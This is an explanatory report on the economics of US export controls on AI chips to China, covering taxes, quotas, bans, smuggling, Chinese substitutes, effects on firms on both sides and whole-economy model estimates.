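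Nvidia has an American rival, AMD, so a tax might still bring a small gain. If two equal companies each decided how many chips to sell, the price would be about $47 and they would earn $1,422 between them. A $20 tax would raise the price to $60 and the country's total earnings to $1,600. But AMD is much smaller than Nvidia, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

The 25% levy in the table resembles the charge on H200 sales to China. It costs the exporting country only $11 and mainly moves money from the company to the government. The company raises its price by $3.33, so foreign buyers pay about a fifth of the levy and the company pays the rest. If foreigners own part of the company, the levy can raise national income. For example, if they owned a quarter of the shares, the levy would raise the total Americans receive in rent and tax revenue from $1,200 to $1,337.

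All of this assumes that China does not respond. If China taxed each imported chip by $20, the company would cut its own price to $50 to limit the fall in sales. Its rent would drop from $1,600 to $900, and China would gain $250 after counting the tax revenue. China could also restrict its own exports, as it has done with quotas on rare earth metals. Ossa and Redding describe such contests as a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each country gains by restricting trade alone but all can end up poorer if everyone does. After the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

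### Tax, quota or ban

A quota of 40 chips has the same effect on the price as a $40 tax, but the rent may go to someone else. Fung and Korinek (2013) explain in *Economics of Export Restrictions as Applied to Industrial Raw Materials* that the government gets the rent if it auctions the right to export, while the exporting companies get it if they sell together at the higher price. The table uses the earlier case in which many companies compete and the chip costs $20.

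| Policy | Chips exported | Who collects the rent | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax of $40 | 40 | Exporter's government | $1,600 |
| Quota of 40, licences auctioned | 40 | Exporter's government | $1,600 |
| Quota of 40, free licences for chipmakers | 40 | Chipmakers | $1,600 |
| Quota of 40, free licences for foreign middlemen | 40 | Middlemen | $1,600 |
| Ban | 0 | Nobody | $0 |
| Ban, with 10 chips smuggled | 10 | Smugglers | $700, less their costs |

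Smugglers can charge $90 for a chip because so few get through. If the maker, like Nvidia, charges every buyer the same price, here $60, it earns its usual $40 on each smuggled chip and the smuggler gets the $30 markup. If 10 chips were smuggled, the ban would then cost the exporting country $1,200 instead of $1,600. Leaks on this scale are realistic, since AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) cites reports that tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

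Taxes and quotas also have different effects when demand grows. If foreign demand rises to p = 120 − q, a $40 tax lets exports grow from 40 chips to 60 while the price stays at $60. A quota keeps exports at 40, and the price rises to $80. The exporting country earns $2,400 either way, but foreign buyers are $1,000 worse off under the quota. A government that wants to limit how many chips a rival has would prefer the quota because it stops exports from growing with demand. The January 2026 terms for the H200 combined a charge with a cap. The government gave the licences away, so any rent the cap created would have gone to the chipmaker.

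### When factories can't make more chips

In the examples so far, a company that loses a market makes fewer chips. But if it has already ordered a fixed number of chips from its factories, it can sell the ones meant for that market to someone else.

Suppose the single company has 200 chips to sell. Foreign buyers take 40 at $60, as before, and American AI developers buy the other 160 at the same price. American demand is p = 100 − q/4, so if a ban forces the company to sell all 200 at home, the price falls to $50.

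| Who gains or loses from the ban | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Chip company | −$2,000 |
| American AI developers | +$1,800 |
| **Exporting country in total** | **−$200** |
| Foreign buyers | −$800 |

The 40 diverted chips would have sold for $60 each abroad and are worth $55 each on average at home, so the country loses only $5 a chip. Most of the company's loss is a gain for American developers, who pay less for the chips they were already buying.

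In *Export Controls*, Bonarriva, Koscielski and Wilson (2009) describe this lower home price as an implicit subsidy to industries that use the product, but warn that it can make those industries inefficient. Pakistan taxed raw cotton exports between 1988 and 1995 to help its yarn makers. The tax worked as a short-term subsidy, but the yarn makers later invested less in new technology. American AI developers with cheap chips would similarly have less reason to design models that need few of them.

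The United States can even gain from an export ban if the chip company charges less than American buyers would pay and makes them wait. If a Chinese company pays $60 for a chip that an American developer would have used to earn $70, the United States loses $10 by exporting it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that this was happening. More customers wanted Nvidia's chips than its manufacturer could supply, so any chips sold to China would have come "at the expense of customers elsewhere", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Nvidia replied that there was no shortage, and that the H20 chips it sold to China were different from the advanced chips American companies wanted.

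More recent evidence supports Allen. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in December 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, and that cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese clients were largely finding other customers (The Business Times, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*). The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but Kress expected no effect on total revenue. She had a reason to reassure investors, but the chip rental market also looks tight. Customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate (Observer).

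Nvidia's point about the H20 could still be right for weaker chips, if making them uses factory lines and memory that the better chips don't need. Diversion isn't automatic either. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong in late 2026 pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

The GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress, would have given American companies the first chance to buy chips bound for China. This only helps if there is a queue for chips, because otherwise an American buyer who values a chip more than a Chinese buyer does can outbid them. If there is a queue, the bill is better for American income than a ban, because the chipmaker can still export whatever Americans don't want. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia lobbied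 against the bill and Congress left it out of the 2025 defence package.

A shortage is unlikely to last forever. Once manufacturers have built enough capacity to serve both markets, a ban leads them to make fewer chips, and its cost rises from $200 back towards $1,600.

### When the buyer can make its own

A ban looks worse for the exporter if the importing country has its own chipmaker. Fung and Korinek model two companies, one in each country, that sell the same product in the importing country. In their model, an export tax moves profit from the taxing country's company to its foreign rival.

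Suppose Huawei can make the chip from the example for $50, while the American company makes it for $20. If each company chooses how many chips to sell, the price in China is about $57. The American company sells 37 chips for a profit of $1,344, and Huawei sells 7 for a profit of $44. After a ban, Huawei is the only seller. It sells 25 chips at $75 each, for a profit of $625. Chinese buyers lose $626 but Huawei gains $581, so China as a whole loses $46, while the United States loses $1,344.

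That result depends heavily on Huawei being able to expand. If Huawei could still make only 7 chips, the price would rise to $93 and China would lose about $672. AI Frontiers cites an estimate of 805,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, far short of what China wanted to buy. So in 2025, at least, China lost much more from the controls than it would have if Huawei could have made as many chips as it liked.

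Over several years, high prices can also lead the buyer to develop a substitute it would not otherwise have wanted. In the example with a single American seller, suppose that China could develop a chip that costs $30 to make, and that developing it and keeping it up to date would cost $1,000 a year. If the American price is $60, the substitute would save Chinese buyers $1,650 a year, so China develops it. The American company then has to match the $30 price, and its rent falls from $1,600 a year to $700.

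If the American company had charged $46 from the start, the substitute would have saved China slightly less than $1,000, and China would have had no reason to pay for it. The company would have earned $1,404 every year. Charging $60 earns it $196 more in the first year but $704 less in every later year. A ban is even worse, because the substitute is then worth $2,450 a year to China and the company earns nothing before the substitute is ready.

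*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese companies do respond in this way. It compared certain products with military uses, whose export the United States restricted in 2007, with similar products that fell just outside the rule. Affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents. This shows that they tried harder to replace American products, but not that they succeeded.

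The exporter also has to convince the buyer that it will keep selling if low prices are to discourage the development of a substitute. *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) finds that a country can gain by committing to future trade policies that influence a rival's research. The United States is poorly placed to make such a commitment on chips. It blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and then allowed them, allowed sales of the H200 in December, and a year later was close to passing a law that would restrict sales again. A Chinese company that expects another ban has good reason to support Huawei, even if Nvidia's chips are cheap today.

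China may also want to make its own chips whatever the exporter charges. Its government set up large semiconductor investment funds in 2014 and 2019, well before the 2022 controls. If China will develop a substitute anyway, the exporter gains nothing from a low price and earns most by charging $60 for as long as it can. Neither possibility favours a ban on income grounds alone.

The exporter might instead try to stop the substitute by blocking the machines needed to make it. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) models American policies that damage China's semiconductor production. In the model, partial damage lowers US real income, while comprehensive damage raises it. A partly effective control on chipmaking machines could therefore reduce American income, although it might still be worth having for security reasons.

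### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that chip restrictions give Huawei a protected home market where it can develop products to sell abroad later. He compared this with 5G, where he thinks the United States gave up its lead to China, according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. Huang accepted that national security should set the limits on exports and said the United States should get the best chips first.

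The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, adds that chipmakers need foreign sales to pay for their research. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) argues that the American market alone is too small to support a globally competitive chip company.

The argument about a protected market fits the model well, since Huawei's profit in the example rises from $44 to $625 after a ban. But Beijing also protects Huawei by requiring Chinese companies to get approval before importing the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Lifting the American controls would therefore recover only part of the lost rent.

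Export controls are less likely to reduce Nvidia's research spending while chips are scarce, because the company can earn the same money from other customers. It made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, so it is not short of cash for research. A smaller future market could still reduce the return on new designs. Ma, Wang and Zhu, in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, estimate that US export controls on China slow technological progress in both countries and reduce American research spending.

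The comparison with 5G is only partly right. AI Frontiers points out that Huawei's 5G equipment has to run Huawei's software, whereas a buyer can run any company's AI model on an Nvidia chip, so selling chips does not create customers for American models. It may create future customers for Nvidia, because Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, is better developed than Huawei's and makes switching expensive.

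### The case for withholding

AI Frontiers argues that chip exports help one American company at the expense of others. Developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 Chinese AI models in 2024. The chips also let Chinese developers serve users in countries where American developers want to sell.

In the example with one American seller, each exported chip earns $40 of rent. If each chip also cost American AI developers $10 in lost profits, the best policy for the United States would be a small export tax that raised the price to $65 and cut sales to 35. A ban would be better than unrestricted sales only if the loss were more than $40 a chip. Even then, a high tax would be better than a ban unless the loss were above $80, because some foreign buyers would pay enough to cover it.

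At Nvidia's recent margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 earns roughly $22,500 of rent. If withholding the chip from China means Nvidia loses the sale, American income rises only if Chinese use of the chip would have reduced American developers' profits by more than $22,500 over its lifetime. That seems unlikely for most chips today, since many of them serve users in China, where the leading American developers have no sales to lose. American users also gain if Chinese competition lowers prices in the United States.

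AI Frontiers also suggests renting out chips in American data centres instead of selling them, since this brings in steady income and lets the owner monitor how customers use them. Renting doesn't necessarily earn more, because a buyer will pay about as much for a chip as it expects to save in rent. But the American owner would also earn the data centre's profit, and would gain if rents rose, as they have for Hopper chips, or lose if they fell.

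Countries that restrict raw material exports have tried something similar, with mixed results. Fung and Korinek report that when China restricted exports of the metal molybdenum in 2007, its exports of more heavily processed molybdenum products rose by 120% that year, though from a very low level. An OECD study by Garsous, Frysalaki and Alan-Lee found that the gains from more recent restrictions on cobalt, lithium and nickel were generally limited to the first stages of processing or went largely to foreign investors. The United States is in a better position than those exporters because it already has the industry that turns chips into AI services.

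The economic case for withholding chips depends mostly on scarcity. If an American customer would pay $28,000 for the $30,000 chip, selling it to China earns the United States only $2,000 more. For withholding to raise American income, the sale would then have to harm American developers by more than $2,000 instead of $22,500, which is much more plausible.

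## What happened to companies on both sides of the controls?

Between 2010 and 2022, American companies lost share value, sales and jobs when the US government restricted exports to their Chinese customers, and they generally did not find new customers. The chipmakers affected by the October 2022 controls have done much better because demand for AI chips has grown quickly. Restricted Chinese companies shrank but spent more on research, and economists disagree about whether these companies invented more as a result.

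### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that American firms need a licence to supply with certain goods. The most important is the Entity List, to which it added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in 2020. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identifies 156 publicly traded American suppliers of companies on these lists, and 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which the government added one of their customers to a list.

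In the 20 trading days after such an announcement, the supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5%, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and multiplying by 156 gives a total of about $130 billion. In a quarter of the cases the shares fell by more than 8%, and in another quarter they rose by more than 2%. Huawei had so many American suppliers that many of the cases share a date, so other news about technology companies that month could have affected the estimate.

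Crosignani and colleagues measured the effect on suppliers' businesses by comparing each supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after. The table shows how the suppliers changed relative to the comparison companies.

| Outcome | Change at affected suppliers |
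| --- | --- |
| Number of customers | −13% |
| Number of American customers | No clear change |
| Revenue | −8% |
| Cash flow | −20% |
| Operating profit | −25% |
| Employees | −7% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No clear change |
| Bank loans for a fixed term | −47% |
| Bank credit lines | No clear change |

The profit figure is less certain than most of the others. Banks also charged the suppliers higher interest and lent to them for shorter periods.

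The suppliers stopped selling to listed companies, as the government intended, but they also dropped other Chinese customers. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese companies than the comparison group did, and started about 40% fewer new ones. (The paper reports 60% to 68% fewer new relationships, apparently because it converted its coefficients into percentages incorrectly.) Some suppliers probably feared further listings. Suppliers can also be liable if a customer passes their goods on to a listed company.

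They did not replace these customers with new ones in the United States, Europe or allied countries in Asia. This result is based on the number of customers, so it doesn't show whether suppliers sold more to existing ones. But revenue also fell, so any such extra sales did not make up for the loss.

The estimated fall in revenue is surprisingly large given that only about 9% of the average supplier's customers were Chinese. Huawei bought far more than a typical customer, which may explain the size of the fall. The main estimates leave out 17 cases in which investors reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer than to the first. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results when they include these cases.

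### What the $130 billion means for national income

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, while national income covers one year at a time, so a $130 billion fall in share value does not mean that national income fell by $130 billion. If investors want a 5% return, $130 billion of share value corresponds to about $6.5 billion of profit a year.

Some of that lost profit goes to American customers as lower prices, which is why the chip company in the earlier example of a ban lost $2,000 but the country lost only $200. Other American companies may also hire workers laid off by suppliers, and foreign shareholders bear part of the loss.

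But share prices also leave out some costs, including the wages that workers lose while they look for new jobs and the tax that the government would have collected on the lost profits. The $130 billion figure is therefore good evidence that investors expected the restrictions to hurt these companies, but it doesn't reliably measure how much poorer the country became.

### How much of this applies to AI chips?

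The New York Fed study is only indirect evidence about the current controls. Most of the listed customers made telecommunications, transport or electronic equipment. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) identified a similar group of 156 American suppliers, 50 of them in semiconductors. The October 2022 rule restricted types of chip for all of China, while the New York Fed study covers limits on sales to named companies. The suppliers' accounts in that study also end in 2022, too early to show much of the rule's effect.

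*Collateral Damage*, a memo from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), nevertheless describes the 2.5% fall in share prices as the response to the October 2022 rule. The memo also gives a more direct measure, an index of 30 large chip companies that fell 8% after the October 2022 announcement and 3% after the October 2023 update, and later recovered. The recovery doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because the AI boom would have raised these share prices anyway.

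Market conditions probably matter more than the type of rule. The suppliers in the New York Fed study struggled to find new buyers, whereas demand for Nvidia's chips has recently exceeded supply.

### Did American companies do less research?

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a 2024 CSIS paper by Andreas Schumacher, covers research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. Schumacher used what managers told investors to decide which companies each set of controls had affected, then compared each company's spending in the two years before the controls with the two years after.

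After the US added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, research spending rose about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose 21% at affected companies and 12% at unaffected ones. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose 68% at affected companies and 27% at unaffected ones. Schumacher found no case in which managers reported that the 2019 controls had reduced innovation.

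These figures rule out a collapse in research, but not a smaller loss. Most of the companies affected in 2022 sold advanced chips or the machines to make them, so they also gained most from the AI boom. If the boom alone would have raised their research spending by 80%, the controls reduced it, even though it rose by 68%. Schumacher gives the boom as one possible explanation for the rise, along with government subsidies and the companies' large market shares. He also chose the 30 companies from a share index as it stood in September 2024, which favours companies that had done well by then.

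The 2019 comparison is more informative because it mostly predates the boom. But Liu, Ruan and Zheng reached a less comforting conclusion about the American suppliers of listed Chinese companies, most of which were not chipmakers. After the listings, the suppliers' patents received fewer citations and were worth less, judging by how share prices moved when the patent office granted them. The suppliers kept spending about the same share of their revenue on research, but their revenue fell, which suggests that they spent fewer dollars on it.

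### A projection of losing the whole Chinese market

*Decoupling Risks*, a 2025 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimated how much American chip companies would lose in the first year if they could sell no chips to China, and if they lost only part of their sales there. It assumed a direct link between revenue and research.

| | 10% of China sales lost | 50% lost | All lost |
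| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $7.7 billion | $38.4 billion | $76.7 billion |
| Research spending | About $1 billion | About $7 billion | About $14 billion |
| Jobs in the chip industry | Over 8,000 | Over 40,000 | Over 80,000 |
| Jobs elsewhere in the economy | Almost 50,000 | Over 200,000 | Almost 500,000 |

ITIF estimates that full decoupling would cost American companies about $77 billion in sales, the value of the chips they sold to China in 2024. They spent 17.7% of their revenue on research, so ITIF assumes that research spending would fall by 17.7% of the lost sales. It also assumes that jobs would fall in proportion to revenue, and that each job lost in the chip industry would eliminate 5.7 others.

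Assuming that research stays at a fixed share of revenue is reasonable, given what Liu, Ruan and Zheng found. Assuming that American companies find no other buyers for the chips when they lose a sale is less reasonable. That may be roughly right for memory chips when factories have spare capacity, but not for AI chips when customers are waiting. The job figures also ignore the work that people who lose their jobs would find elsewhere.

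ITIF describes full decoupling as hypothetical. The $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including memory and sensors, but the actual controls mainly cover the most advanced chips. The projection is so closer to an upper limit on first-year lost sales than to an estimate of what the controls have cost. ITIF does not disclose in the report who paid for it. Its author, Trelysa Long, is a policy analyst at ITIF and previously interned at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group.

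### How Chinese companies responded

Chinese companies on the US Entity List lost far more than their American suppliers did. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses the accounts of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%. Listing had no clear effect on solvency, the ability to cover debts, so most listed companies shrank but stayed in business.

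Some of that lost revenue may have moved to new firms with the same owners. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, could not track whether listed companies set up new firms to get around the restrictions. If a listed company shifted half its sales to a new affiliate, its own accounts would show a large loss of revenue that its owners had not suffered.

Other Chinese companies gained. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies formed about 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable companies did, and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Investors seem to have expected this. In the days around a listing, shares in the listed company's Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48%, while shares in its American suppliers fell by 2.93%, according to a conference poster by Liu, Ruan and Zheng. China as a whole may not have benefited,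 since the listed companies may have paid more for worse parts.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng also looked at research by 46 companies that were trading on mainland Chinese stock exchanges when the United States listed them. The companies' annual research spending rose by 195 million to 248 million yuan, depending on the method, compared with an average of 684 million. They also filed more patents. So did hundreds of Chinese companies that the United States had not listed but that imported the same products from it, perhaps because they feared being listed next.

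The evidence on the listed companies' Chinese suppliers is less clear. An early draft of the study reports more patents at these suppliers in its summary but fewer in its detailed results. The poster reports an increase, mainly at state-owned suppliers.

Higher research spending is consistent with how companies responded to the 2007 rule on products with military uses. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the affected companies' patents in technologies related to the restricted products rose by 65.1%, more than their patents on other subjects.

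However, the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that the Entity List reduced both the number and the quality of Chinese companies' patents. The study compared 182 restricted companies with others that had similar patent records beforehand. The entire decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies that already had more patents suffered less.

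The two results on patents are hard to reconcile fully. In their early draft, Liu, Ruan and Zheng compared restricted companies mainly with others in the same industry, which filed only about half as many patents on average, so some of the apparent increase could be a difference that existed before the listings. Their poster compares changes over time and still shows an increase. Another possible explanation is that losing American partners reduced patents at first and higher spending raised them later. Cao and colleagues used patent data only up to 2021, soon after many of the listings.

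For China, higher research spending is partly a cost of the controls. A company that spends 200 million yuan to develop a part it used to import is worse off until the new part is cheaper or better than the old one, although other Chinese companies may learn from its work.

### Nvidia since 2025

After the US government suddenly restricted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and materials it could no longer use. In May, it told investors that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Its shares rose anyway because investors had feared worse, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

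Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate Nvidia's loss. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and would have sold for $12,000. If Nvidia has already made the chip and can't sell it to anyone, it loses $12,000, not $17,000. If it hasn't made the chip yet, it loses only the $7,000 profit. Nvidia can also recover some of the loss if the rules change, and the government allowed some H20 sales again from August 2025.

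Nvidia has since grown with very few direct sales to China. Licensed H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion on H200s in the first half of its financial year. Yet its total revenue in the following quarter was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier and more than all American chip companies' sales to China in 2024.

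This shows that Nvidia did not need direct sales to China to grow, but not how much it would have earned with them. The 1% figure also excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Until October 2025, Nvidia reported sales by billing address, and Singapore accounted for about 22% of them, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. It is unclear how much of that served Chinese customers. Nvidia's smaller rival AMD still earned 22% of its revenue in China in 2025, so a stricter rule could hurt AMD more.

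The November 2026 rule on rented computing tests how much these indirect sales are worth, but the first share price movements are hard to interpret. Nvidia's shares fell 4.1% on 16 November, the day the government released the rule, and an index of chip companies fell 5.3%, according to the German report *KI-Chips*. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index with many technology companies, fell 2.5%. Nvidia therefore did worse than the broader market but better than the chip index, so the rule's apparent effect on it depends on which comparison is used.

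Other news affected the price. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive the week before, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), and the company was about to publish its quarterly results. On 20 November the chip index fell another 10.7%, after Reuters reported that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting, according to *US-Chip-Exportregel* (2026).

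Hong Kong's Hang Seng Tech Index fell 13% in about two weeks. Alibaba, which had rented computing power from a Singapore company under investigation in the United States, had one of the largest falls. This is consistent with the rule hurting Chinese AI developers, but American technology shares were falling at the same time.

Sales figures will be better evidence, but they will arrive later. Data centres that already serve the affected Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That deadline falls in mid-February 2027, so most of any lost sales would appear in chipmakers' accounts after that.

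## What do models of the whole economy estimate for each side and for third countries?

In models of the whole economy, US controls on chips and other advanced goods reduce China's income or output by roughly 0.3% to 1.1%, and that of the US by much less. Other countries mostly gain a little, provided they can keep selling to China. The models predate the AI boom or use data from before it, so they are more reliable about who gains and loses than about how much.

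### From an export ban to national income

The company studies measured what American suppliers lost, while general equilibrium models try to count the effects on everyone else too.

An economist starts with data on what each country buys from every other country and what each industry uses as inputs, then chooses a few numbers that describe behaviour. The most important is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers when relative prices change. The economist then imposes the ban, either by removing some products from those China can buy or by making them much more expensive. A computer searches for the wages and prices at which supply again equals demand in every market, and the economist compares what each country can buy before and after the ban.

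Suppose that advanced chips account for 1% of China's spending, that half of that spending goes to American chips, and that the United States bans the export of 80% of its varieties, measured by value. China then loses 40% of the chips it used to buy, by value, and buyers switch to the remaining chips, which suit them less well. The standard formula multiplies the cost of getting the same use out of chips by (1 − 0.4)^(−1/(σ − 1)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between chip varieties. If σ is 6, the cost rises by 11%. Since chips are 1% of spending, China's real income falls by about 0.1%.

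After this first effect, Chinese buyers also bid up the price of the chips they can still get, which helps the companies that make them. American chipmakers need fewer workers, and as the workers they no longer need look for jobs in other industries, American wages fall slightly compared with wages abroad. American exports of all kinds then sell for a little less, which worsens the US terms of trade.

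### Banning some varieties of chip

Funke and Wende's 2022 model divides the world into the United States, China and everyone else. Each region makes advanced chips that are hard to replace, lower-grade chips that are easier to replace, and three other kinds of goods. If the United States bans half of its chip varieties from export to China, Chinese GDP falls by about 0.3%. A ban on 80% lowers it by just over 0.6%. The loss grows faster than the ban, probably because each variety is harder to do without when fewer are left. If the rest of the world joins in and bans 80% of its advanced varieties too, Chinese GDP falls by almost 1.1% in the following year.

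The United States loses less than China. The American chip industry earns less and makes fewer varieties, but American high-tech manufacturers gain from cheaper chips. In China, high-tech manufacturers shrink while makers of lower-grade chips earn more. Other countries produce more advanced chips if the United States acts alone, but their chip industries shrink if they join the ban.

Funke and Wende also modeled a version in which the other countries put a 400% tax on their chip exports to China instead of banning them. The tax makes a chip five times as expensive, so a fixed budget buys 80% fewer. China loses about as much as under the ban, because the tax it pays offsets the benefit of keeping access to every variety. The countries that impose the tax do better than under a ban because they collect revenue from it. The United States could not openly do the same, because its Constitution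 forbids taxes on exports.

### When restrictions slow the spread of technology

Trade and foreign investment also transfer technology between countries. Jinji and Ozawa (2024), in *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China*, model this with 2016 data for 89 countries. In their model, many countries can use a technology at once, and its owner earns a fee wherever others use it, unlike in an uncompensated transfer. If the United States withholds a technology, China produces less and the United States loses the fees.

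In the harsher scenario, access to the restricted technology falls by 80% and the cost of trade rises by 20%. With σ = 6, the higher cost alone cuts trade by 60%, to 1.2^(−5) of its earlier level. In the milder scenario, access falls by 20% and the cost of trade rises by 5%, which alone cuts trade by 22%. When the United States and China restrict each other, welfare, which here depends only on what people consume, falls in both countries and in the world as a whole.

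China depends more than the United States does on technology trade between the two countries. Jinji and Ozawa estimate from investment flows that the United States supplies 19% of the foreign technology China pays for, while China accounts for 2% of what the United States earns from technology abroad. Japan gains slightly in most of the scenarios, because it relies little on Chinese technology and domestic production replaces the imports it loses.

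These results provide little evidence about AI chips in particular, because the restricted goods include medicines, cars and ships, and make up 43% of all trade among the 89 countries.

Ma and colleagues' model also includes research. In it, companies do more research when they have a larger market, and countries learn from the goods they import. They estimate how much countries learn this way from patent citations, treating a Chinese patent that cites an American one, for example, as a sign that knowledge has spread. They find that a 1% change in trade changes the flow of knowledge by about 0.31%, so halving China's purchases from an American industry would cut what it learns from that industry by 19%.

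The models represent US export controls as a tax on exports to China in six broad sectors with military uses, including chemicals, machinery and electronics. They start from the world economy of 2015 to 2019.

| Change in real income (%) | 30% export tax | 100% export tax | 30% export tax, technology fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | −0.39 | −0.82 | −0.03 |
| United States | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
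| South Korea | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.01 |
| Taiwan | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Japan | +0.07 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| European Union | +0.03 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Mexico | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

More than nine-tenths of China's loss comes from slower technological progress. American companies also do 1.1% less research in computers and electronics under the 30% tax, because their market is smaller. Ma and colleagues see an economic reason to tighten controls, because the higher tax hurts China more and the United States slightly less. But the American losses under the two taxes differ by only 0.01% of income, which is far too small to support a policy.

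The estimated American loss is probably too low, because the model counts tax revenue that a real export control would not bring in.

The model also predicts that Chinese research in computers and electronics falls by 1.2%. Studies of Chinese companies, however, found that those facing restrictions spent more on research. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the sector contains many companies that faced no restrictions, but the model may underestimate how hard China would try to replace American technology.

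### Which tariff on China would be best for the United States?

Ma and colleagues also calculate the taxes and subsidies on trade with China that would raise American income most if China did not retaliate. They find that the United States should subsidise its exports in several high-tech sectors. In computers and electronics, the best policy combines a 65% export subsidy with a 166% tariff on imports of the same goods from China. The larger market leads American companies in that sector to do almost five times as much research. Real income rises by 3.95% in the United States and by 6.49% in China, which learns from the extra imports.

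This is a formal version of the chipmakers' argument that foreign sales pay for research, but the size of the gain is hard to believe. Ma and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers raises the output of ideas by 87%. The studies they cite for this number imply a rise of about 40% to 50%, but they chose a higher number to compensate for differences elsewhere in their model. If they hold research fixed, the best policy raises American income by 0.35% and lowers China's by 0.12%.

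The case for export subsidies becomes much weaker if the government can subsidise American production directly. If the United States wanted to make China poorer as well as itself richer, its best policy would be an export tax high enough to stop the trade.

### What happened to actual trade

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, uses monthly trade records from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of unrestricted chip-related products to China. After the controls, US chip exports to China fell by 22% or 36%, depending on the method. US exports of chipmaking equipment showed no clear change.

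Other exporters sold China 66% more equipment, or about $11.5 billion a year. The European Union's equipment exports rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%.

Third countries gained sales, but not in the way Funke and Wende's model predicts. On average, their chip exports did not clearly rise to replace the missing American ones. Taiwan, one of the main winners in Ma and colleagues' model, sold China 26% fewer chips and 38% less equipment. Its chip industry works closely with American companies and must follow many US rules, so it could not simply take over the lost sales. Taiwan may still have gained overall, because the AI boom gave its factories plenty of other customers.

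The surge in equipment sales also overstates how much other countries gained from the controls. Chinese companies were probably stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions in 2023, and China was already paying for new chip factories. When Bonnet and colleagues allow for changes in China's demand for broader groups of products, the estimated increase falls from 66% to 37%. Sales made earlier than planned bring no lasting gain, and only part of the revenue is extra income.

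Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of 4% to 7% would have reduced American chip exports by as much as the controls did. Ma and colleagues' 30% tax seems severe by comparison. At the elasticity they use for electronics, it would cut sales by about three-quarters before other prices adjust.

The trade study's customs categories mix restricted chips with ordinary ones, so a complete ban on a few products appears in the data as a small tax on many products. The study also leaves out computers and servers, so it misses the many AI chips that cross borders inside servers.

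### Southeast Asia after the November 2026 rule

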